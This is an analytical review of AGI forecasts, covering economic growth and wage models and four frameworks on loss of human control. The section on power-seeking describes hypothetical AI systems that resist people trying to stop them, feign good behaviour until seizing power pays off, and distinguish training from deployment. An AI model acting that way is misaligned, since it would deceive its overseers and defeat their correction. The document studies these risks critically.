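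Once AI does the research, research effort grows in step with output too. A 1% rise in output then leads to a further rise of

*r* / (1 − *a*) per cent

With *a* at 0.4, this is 0.35 / 0.6, or 0.58. The first 1% leads to another 0.58%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop makes the country richer but fades out. With *a* at 0.8, it is 0.35 / 0.2, or 1.75. Each round is bigger than the one before, and growth speeds up without limit. The threshold is an *a* of 0.65, so in this model explosive growth requires AI to take over much of ordinary production as well as research.

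The condition doesn't determine how long each round takes, and an increase in research can take decades to have its full effect. The growth it describes also can't go on forever. If the first doubling of output took ten years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, output would become infinite within twenty years. In practice, limits on energy or raw materials, or the buildup of waste heat, would stop the process well before that.

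Growth can reach 30% without any new ideas if machines can do all the work, including building machines:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − wear

Korinek and colleagues put American capital at $3.50 for each dollar of yearly output. At that ratio, reinvesting 35% of output and losing 5% of machines a year to wear would give yearly growth of 5%. If AI workers were so cheap that a dollar of machines produced a dollar of output a year, the same rates of reinvestment and wear would give 30%. The result therefore depends heavily on the cost of building and running an AI worker, which nobody knows for AGI.

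In Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both production and research. Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory reached a similar conclusion about the feedback between machines and ideas, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, even with delays to investment. Yet they gave only about even odds that such AI, if built, would cause explosive growth by 2100. Regulation, physical limits and trouble controlling the systems could all prevent it.

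### The slowest task

When machines make some tasks very cheap, the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of costs. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*, after William Baumol, who noticed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day.

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work in an economy and makes it steadily cheaper, while people keep the other 20% and get no faster at it. Everyone who loses a job moves to the human tasks. How much output grows then depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily the economy can use more of the cheap tasks in place of the expensive ones. At an elasticity of 0, it can't substitute at all, just as a car needs four wheels however cheap engines become. At 1, it spends the same share of its money on each task even as prices change.

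| Cost of the machines' tasks | Output at elasticity 0 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| A tenth | 3.6 times | 4.9 times | 6.3 times |
| A hundredth | 4.8 times | 12.8 times | 40 times |
| Nothing | 5 times | 25 times | Unlimited |

(At an elasticity of 0.5, the new cost of a unit of output is (0.2 + 0.8 × √*c*)², where *c* is the cost of the machines' tasks compared with before. For a hundredth, this is 0.28², or 0.078, and 1 / 0.078 is 12.8.)

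As the first row shows, all three economies look the same while AI's savings are modest, which makes the dispute hard to settle with today's data. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 but note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

Bottlenecks also limit the eventual level of output more than growth along the way. If the cost of the tasks machines do fell by 99% within ten years, the middle economy would grow by 29% a year for that decade, with people still doing a fifth of the original tasks. If people kept half the tasks instead, output would grow by 13% a year, reaching 3.3 times its starting level. Someone who expects bottlenecks to keep growth in single digits must therefore believe that people will keep a large share of the work or that automation will be slow.

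Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect growth to accelerate slowly. They measured how much automation had contributed to American growth since 1950 and simulated the same process continuing. By 2040, twenty years into the simulation, output is only 4% higher than it would have been with constant growth, and by 2060 it is 19% higher. Growth rises to at least 5% a year, but this takes about 75 years.

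Part of the reason is that automating a task brings no immediate gain. A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, and saves money only later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti put the difference at 5 percentage points a year or more. If a task costs $100 by either method today and the machine's cost falls by 5% a year, that cost will take about 14 years to reach $50. They also calculated that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, essentially all productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been lost, even though the existing machines would have kept improving.

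This is the best evidence for slow acceleration because the numbers come from history. Relying on history is also its main weakness as a guide to AGI, which might take over as many tasks in a few years as past machines did in decades. Jones and Tonetti also asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks each industry had automated at different dates. They describe this as the weak link in their results and call the paper very preliminary.

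*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that bottlenecks in research can also prevent explosive growth, even when AI automates the production of ideas. If a new drug still needs a five-year trial in human patients, a million AI chemists could propose more drugs but couldn't make the trials any faster. In production, growth can stay steady even with near-complete automation. Each newly automated task raises machines' share of income, but falling prices for the tasks already automated lower that share, and the two effects can balance.

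### Why output can soar while wages fall

Workers' total pay is output multiplied by labour's share of income. If output rises by a third and labour's share falls by a quarter, total pay does not change, because 4/3 × 3/4 = 1.

This is almost exactly what happens in the most extreme of three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. By 2030, when the scenarios end, AI does 4% of the economy's work in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. In all three, AI affects office and professional work, and people still do the physical work. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

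| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% before) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

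In the extreme scenario, capital owners' income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while workers' total income is only 0.5% higher. Electricians do very well because AI makes the country richer but can't do electrical work. Office workers lose out because many of them compete for fewer tasks, and retraining takes time.

Even the average wage can fall. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 to check some invoices, and software can do it for $95. The country saves $5, but the $95 goes to the owners of the software and computers, and the clerk has to look for other work. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Workers gain if the savings are large or if investors quickly build enough new machines, because plentiful machines make the remaining workers more productive. If machines stay scarce, their owners can charge more for them, and workers can lose more from the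 higher prices than they gain from the savings.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what its owners can charge for its use. Under this assumption, the average wage rises in all three scenarios. By their approximate formula, it would fall in the substantial scenario if the stock grew by less than about 1.3% for every 1% rise. The threshold is lower in the extreme scenario, at about 1%, because AI saves more on each task. A technology that replaces many people can therefore be worse for wages if it saves a little on each task than if it saves a lot.

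All this assumes that people remain better or cheaper than machines at some work. Once machines can do everything, their cost puts a ceiling on wages, since no firm would pay a person more than it would pay for a machine that does the same job. Suppose a robot that can replace a nurse costs $200,000 a year at first, and the cost halves every two years. Nurses' wages are safe while the robot costs more than they do, but after ten years it costs $6,250 a year, and no nurse can earn more than that. Meanwhile, output soars because the country can build as many robot nurses as it wants, and nurses who own shares in robot companies could still be rich. Karger and colleagues describe a 2024 model of Korinek's in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI while wages collapse, unless the government redistributes income.

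The ceiling doesn't apply where customers insist on a person. In slides on monetary policy under AGI, Korinek describes a fast-growing machine economy, where goods keep getting cheaper, alongside a human economy in which the "human touch" is the bottleneck. If people keep paying for human priests, athletes and carers, those workers share in the wealth.

Jones and Tonetti simulate automating nearly everything and automating everything, and the long-run results are very different. If people keep even a small set of tasks forever, labour's share of income eventually rises towards 100%, because those tasks become the only expensive thing left, and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. If machines take over those tasks too, capital's share rises to 100% and income becomes infinite in finite time. Output per person is almost the same on both paths for the next 75 years, so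 a government couldn't tell from GDP alone which path it was on.

### GATE

The models so far take the amount of automation as given or extend past trends. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is meant to derive the amount of automation from spending on computers. *GATE* (2025) describes the model's three connected parts.

The first part turns investment in chips, data centres and research into *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into automation. Training larger models lets AI do more kinds of task, and running more copies gets more of each task done. The third is a standard growth model, in which people, AI and other capital produce output. Some of that output goes back into chips and research.

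An imaginary planner decides how much to invest at each point to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version of the model, the planner knows the future, including how much computing power it takes to automate everything.

With its default settings, the model produces world economic growth of 23% in 2027, compared with a historical average of about 3.5%. Two economists who discuss it in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found that hard to believe. The figure is probably high because the model's planner knows full automation is coming and, facing no doubtful shareholders, starts building for it at once.

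Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results with three complications switched on together: the planner undervalues some of the benefits of research, the planner is unsure how far automation can go, and workers who lose their tasks never find others. Growth is slower with these complications but still becomes explosive around full automation. It reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

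Users can change dozens of settings in the online version of *GATE*, but the speed of automation depends mainly on the FLOP gap, which is how much more computing power AI needs to automate all tasks than to begin automating a substantial share of them. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would take three years to cross a thousandfold gap and eight years to cross a hundred-millionfold gap. The speed also depends on the total computing power needed for full automation and the cost of expanding chip production quickly. Once automation is under way, its effect on growth depends on how easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones, as in the bottleneck example.

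Nobody knows the size of the gap, or whether computing power alone can close it. The model leaves out shortages of training data, which could make automation slower than it predicts, and any effect of AI on research outside computing, which could make growth faster. It has no prices, wages or interest rates, so economists can't check it against markets. Its most important limit is that it assumes full automation is possible. With the uncertainty switched on, the planner may doubt this but eventually learns that it is true. The complications can therefore test whether delays and doubts would prevent explosive growth on the way to full automation, but not whether full automation will happen.

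### Double-digit growth within fifteen years

The Markus' Academy talk *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (February 2026) compared forecasts ranging from annual growth of 10–20%, from Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, to 0.5% in total over a decade, from Acemoglu. The speaker, economist Nick Bloom, suggested that managers' expectations may be the best data available because there is so little precedent.

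Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are improving very rapidly and that even a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth. They still consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They recommend asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years before asking how fast it will grow. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%.

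One argument is that double-digit economic growth requires five things at once. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what it automates, rather than on things that still need human workers or scarce land. Someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI must make technology advance explosively by automating research.

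The second requirement is the most persuasive, since it is the Baumol effect again. The fifth doesn't seem necessary for a few years of very fast growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% in 2030, even though faster research has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Research adds so little because its budget is a fixed share of GDP, physical tasks slow it down, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

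Korinek also co-wrote a 2026 model in which automated research does cause explosive growth. His work, including the 2024 model of collapsing wages, covers most of the range in this dispute. The results differ because each model works out the consequences of a different assumption, not because he changed his mind. Economists who answer surveys have to weigh those assumptions, and they mostly expect much less growth than the explosive models produce, as a later section describes.

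Moll has also publicly bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If he wins, that will be evidence against the fastest forecasts but little evidence against explosive growth in general, since he would win even if growth reached 12%.

### What would count against each model

Each of these results depends on an assumption, so slow growth alone does not refute any of the models of full automation. The useful test is whether a model's result fails to appear when its assumption holds or, for models that extend a trend, whether that trend clearly breaks.

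| Model | Main assumption | Result | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based accounting (Acemoglu) | Firms automate about 5% of work in ten years, at modest savings | About 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year | AI does far more than 5% of work, at large savings, by 2034 |
| Full automation (Erdil and Besiroglu) | AI can replace people in most or all tasks | Growth of 30% a year or more, by default | AI can do nearly all work cheaply, firms are free to use it, and growth stays in single digits for many years |
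| Weak links (Jones and Tonetti) | Automation continues much as it has since 1950, and tasks depend on one another | Output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 | Several years of growth above 5% in the 2030s |
| Scenarios to 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of work, none of it physical | Growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in 2030 | AI does 30% of work in 2030, at large savings, and GDP is barely above its old trend |
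| Wages after AGI (Korinek, 2024) | Machines can do all work, and the government doesn't redistribute income | Output soars and wages collapse | Machines do every job more cheaply than people, and wages keep rising |
| *GATE* | Enough computing power automates everything, and investors plan far ahead | World growth of 23% in 2027 by default, and 12% with 40% of tasks automated | Ordinary world growth in 2027 (against the default settings), or a vast rise in effective compute with little more automation (against the model itself) |

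## Arguments about loss of control and social change

The growth models in the previous section mostly assume that people would still own the machines, collect the taxes and make the laws after AGI. Four widely read frameworks address whether that would remain true. Their arguments are mainly verbal, and their conclusions differ on whether people would lose control, how, and how soon.

### Power-seeking in six steps

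An agent with almost any goal has a reason to gain power, because power helps it achieve the goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) builds its argument on this idea. An AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, unlike radiation from a wrecked reactor, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act to prevent the cleanup.

He is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. His argument has six steps, and he gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have come true.

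| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
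| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically worsens the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who thinks events since then have settled the first two steps would get 9.9% from his other four numbers.

Step 5 is the most promising place to challenge the argument. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but it is far short of humans losing control, and people respond to disasters. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. If AI systems began stealing money or seizing infrastructure, companies would recall products and governments would pass laws.

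Carlsmith accepts all this, which is why he puts step 5 at only 40%, but he gives three reasons why correction might fail. AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from early failures. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so that careful developers lose to careless ones. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk. These are good reasons to think correction could fail, but they don't establish how likely failure is, so the 40% remains a personal judgement.

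### The dispute over multiplying

Small errors in a chain like this compound. If Carlsmith had put each of the first five steps ten percentage points higher, the product would be 12%. Ten points lower would give 1.8%. When he used his own low and high guesses for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Random errors could push the result either way, but some critics think that long chains push it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk, calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". One cause is that people are reluctant to sound certain. Someone who never gives a step more than a 90% chance, even when it is sure to happen, will give an inevitable outcome at most a 53% chance if it is split into six steps and 28% if it is split into twelve.

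People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By step 5, AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning and safeguard. Someone who pictures today's world instead might give step 5 a 10% chance, which would lower the final estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%.

Carlsmith tried to check for these biases by rewriting the argument with three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. He also reworded the steps to describe things going well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This consistency is weak evidence against bias, because he already knew what the six steps implied and tried to keep his answers consistent. A better test would give the short version to one random group of experts and the long version to another. Using fewer steps also has a risk, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

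There is also no single correct way to divide the argument into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts the evidence under a related list of claims, including the claim, which Carlsmith does not list separately, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

The product is the probability of only one route to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system without all three properties might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out the possibility that AI helps a small group seize power. The match between his 5% and the median in Grace and colleagues' survey means little, because their question covered any kind of AI advance and had no deadline.

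### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. The paper starts by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so a company that ignores what people want has trouble finding staff or customers.

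People lose influence over their government once AI can do their work. In a hypothetical country, taxes on wages and on workers' spending supply 80% of the government's revenue, so a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. Forty years later, taxes on AI companies supply 90%, and AI also does most of the policing. A strike would now do the government little harm. This change could happen without any change to voting law.

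Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers have to pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for machines. If students expect AI to take over a profession, they stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

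The outcome could be *relative* or *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative form, GDP would be high and people may be richer than today, through shares or government payments, but have little say in what the economy produces. In the absolute form, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Even in a booming economy, a family would be poorer if its income rose by half while food, rent and electricity costs tripled.

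*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the argument into a causal diagram in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they then can't afford to live. Nobody in the diagram intends harm and no single system causes it, so making each AI system safer would not be enough. Much of the protection would have to come later in the sequence, from how society uses AI and whether people without jobs receive an income.

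Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop a loss of control even if they noticed it, because each system they might use to protect themselves is under pressure from the others. For example, voters could ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeeded, they would grow richer and could spend more on both.

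This argument explains why resistance would be hard, but only if people lose political power about as fast as they lose their jobs. In a democracy, the first 20% of workers to lose their jobs would still have votes and plenty of time to use them. Countries that live on oil are the nearest precedent, and their outcomes are mixed. Norway stayed democratic, while some Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and, like every country so far, it still needs its people, including nurses, soldiers and officials.

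An economic objection seems stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, nearly all income eventually goes to workers as long as people keep a few essential tasks. Those workers would have more bargaining power than any union has today. So gradual disempowerment would be complete only if AI took over practically all essential work, including physical work and the supervision of other AI systems. Partial automation could still weaken many people's position, as it does for office workers in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

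*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a fair challenge to any slow scenario, because AI companies need customers, stable electricity grids and peaceful trade in chips, and a society in which most people were losing their livelihoods might not provide them. But if AI development later resumed under the same pressures, an interruption would only delay the loss of influence.

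### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They therefore expect it to bring great change, but under human control and with both the benefits and the dangers arriving over decades.

Their main premise is that AI affects society when people use it, not when a laboratory builds it. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the product, for example to make simple apps. Then organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth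 century, although the costs of the delay are well known.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that after an AI system is invented, people will have many chances to influence its effects before they are fully felt. They favour *resilience*, which means preparing institutions to absorb and respond to harms that nobody can predict. They also think that keeping AI under control isn't particularly hard and doesn't require solving *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems' goals match people's. In the long run, they expect AI to do most cognitive tasks, while people control AI systems and decide what to use them for.

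The obvious objection is that AI might remove the speed limits itself. If AI systems could improve their own design (*recursive self-improvement*), they might soon be able to run a business or redesign an air traffic system better than the people whose slowness is now the obstacle. The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", considers this the main point of disagreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits lie outside the AI system, so no improvement to its design can overcome them. They argue that a system must learn to do real jobs reliably by doing them, which takes time. This is convincing for hospitals, courts and other settings that need legal permission or physical trials, but less so for AI research, where a laboratory can install a new model the day it is ready and run experiments on its own computers. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement,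 but also that their whole position was more likely to be wrong if it happened. METR estimates that AI help accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which is still short of AI improving itself without people but closer to it than they expected.

New models by themselves don't count for or against this framework. When people disappointed by GPT-5 adopted Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the two objected because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. But they have made some predictions that could prove false, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events. Professionals beat the bots very narrowly in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, so that prediction still holds, but only barely.

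Another test is everyday usefulness. Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*. It is arguable whether one does, since Mollick and Hong reached very different verdicts on the latest models.

### A story with numbers underneath

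"AI 2027", published the same month, is a story told almost month by month. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, progress accelerates, and superintelligence arrives within about a year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company races ahead and AI wipes out humanity, and another in which the company slows down and people keep control.

The authors work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of them, Eli Lifland, explained why they chose to write a story in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). Readers can disagree with a concrete scenario by pointing to the event they find unlikely. They are also more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument, and a story makes the danger feel more real. This vividness is also a weakness, because each added detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true.

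The method used for AI 2027, asking at each point in the story what was most likely to happen next, also tends to produce early dates. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who always picks the most likely duration finishes in four years, but the chance of finishing that soon is 6%, and the median is seven years. Its authors have said that the story ran faster than their median forecasts. That is a fair defence, though the title made 2027 the date most people remembered.

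Behind the story is a model of how fast AI speeds up AI research. The main quantities are the computing power available, how much AI helps programmers, and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The model's outputs are dates for a series of milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
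- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually everything.

It is hard to decide how high a measurement must be to show that one of these has arrived. The project first used METR's time horizon, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would do. They now prefer to measure how much more productive AI makes programmers. If programmers are 1.5 times as productive with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, the multiple will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months.

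AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a simple extrapolation from the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The project gives this extrapolation some weight but points out that revenue trends change all the time.

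The authors have revised their forecasts in both directions. In the table, *strong AGI* means AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median dates for strong AGI: 2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Thomas Larsen) |
| November 2025 | The same medians move to 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
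| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, and a top-expert-dominating AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 |

The first two rows come from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by authors from both frameworks. The third comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rows don't all describe the same milestone, so the table shows the direction of each change better than its size.

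The November 2026 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases them mainly on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.7), which puts the world five months ahead of the story. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

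They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
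| Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among the five methods' dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods depend on overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The first method also keeps only a small fraction of the runs of a model that had just been badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish why it was wrong. Still, the error came from progress being faster than they expected, and most of their methods leave out any further acceleration from automation. Their forecast deserves to be taken seriously as a forecast about AI research.

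It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the story. Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Similarly, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast for 2025, from 413 forecasters, was about right on benchmark scores but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

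### What literature reviews add

A systematic review searches for everything published on a question, using rules fixed in advance so that the reviewer can't pick only convenient studies. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) applied this method to AGI in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*. Their search of three databases in August 2020 produced 136 records. They removed duplicates and irrelevant articles, added five from bibliographies, and ended up with 16 articles.

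Half of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, two examined existing laws or standards, and one was a survey. Only three specified what the AGI would do. McLean and colleagues point out that the usual risk assessment methods need a description of the system's tasks and goals, so researchers couldn't apply them to the other 13. None of the 16 dealt specifically with weapons or health care.

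The review did produce a useful checklist of six categories of risk: AGI escaping its owners' control, unsafe goals, a careless race to build AGI first, poor ethics, inadequate management and threats to humanity's existence. A group writing forecasting questions can use it to find risks they have missed. But counting articles doesn't show which risks are likely, partly because the views of eight philosophers who have read the same book are not independent evidence.

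The evidence base was thin partly because McLean and colleagues excluded books, conference papers, preprints and commentaries, where most of this debate takes place. The same rules would have excluded all four frameworks above, none of which first appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

In a newer review, *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found more articles but were no more impressed by them. They searched two databases in September 2024 for articles on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 of 233. Their search wasn't limited to AGI, so comparing the two reviews' totals doesn't measure the field's growth. They found bold claims with little support, such as that machines will become aware of their own mortality, although they had expected journals in these databases to hold authors to high standards of argument. Few articles considered infrastructure, politics or the power of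 large technology companies.

They advise studying the conditions that a feared future would require, instead of the worst that could happen. This is sensible, but they searched too early to include Kulveit and colleagues or Narayanan and Kapoor, who do much of what they recommend. Their criticism also applies only partly to Carlsmith, who lists his conditions one by one.

### Where the frameworks contradict each other

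Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about AGI to three *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. They are whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast AI's abilities will then grow, and how fast people will adopt it. The strength of institutions also matters for control and social change.

| | Growth in ability | Adoption | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
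| Carlsmith | Any speed, but fast growth leaves less time to correct mistakes | Strong incentives to deploy, even at some risk | Have a fair chance of containing even very costly failures |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual growth is enough | Wide, because competition forces it | Stop serving people once they no longer need them |
| AI as normal technology | May be fast, but matters less than use | Slow, over decades | Can adapt if people strengthen them |
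| "AI 2027" | Explosive once AI automates AI research | Use inside AI companies is enough to start with | Too slow, unless companies and governments choose to slow down |

Some of these differences are only differences in conditions. The joint statement in Asterisk says that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. Both sets of authors signed it. Carlsmith and Kulveit and colleagues are also compatible, since they describe separate routes to the same outcome. If Carlsmith's route has a 5% chance and the gradual one has an 8% chance in worlds that escape the first, the chance that people lose control by one or the other is 5% + 0.95 × 8%, or 12.6%. (The 8% is invented.)

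Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment. If firms take fifty years to hand over their work to AI, people may lose their influence in fifty years instead of ten. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend much of their time supervising AI systems, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate supervision, because a firm that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't. These predictions can't both be right about the same industry, and we can already look for evidence. If regulators allow banks and hospitals to drop human approval, and those that do so take customers from those that keep it, that would favour Kulveit and colleagues' prediction.

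"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" contradict each other on two points. One is whether AI that is good enough at research can get round obstacles in the outside world. The other is whether people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people could, while "AI 2027" predicts that other safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

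Narayanan and Kapoor warn against a compromise between the two frameworks, such as planning for superintelligence in the 2040s, because each framework is a connected set of beliefs about causes and a compromise may be inconsistent. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything. A planner who can't choose between the frameworks should therefore keep both forecasts and give each a weight, as in the mixtures described earlier, instead of averaging the dates.

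For a while, no early test could distinguish the two camps. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In a joint statement that November, they said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the proofs of autumn 2026 have already shown both camps to be wrong about scientific discovery. They no longer agree about when strong AGI will arrive. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor said that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

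## Joining opinion to theory through conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts let researchers use theory and expert opinion together. They use a theoretical framework to divide a question into parts, ask experts for a numerical estimate for each part, and combine the estimates arithmetically.

The simplest version uses scenarios. Suppose experts give rapid AI progress a 20% chance. They think labour force participation has a 40% chance of falling below 55% if progress is rapid, and a 5% chance if it is not. The overall chance is

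0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

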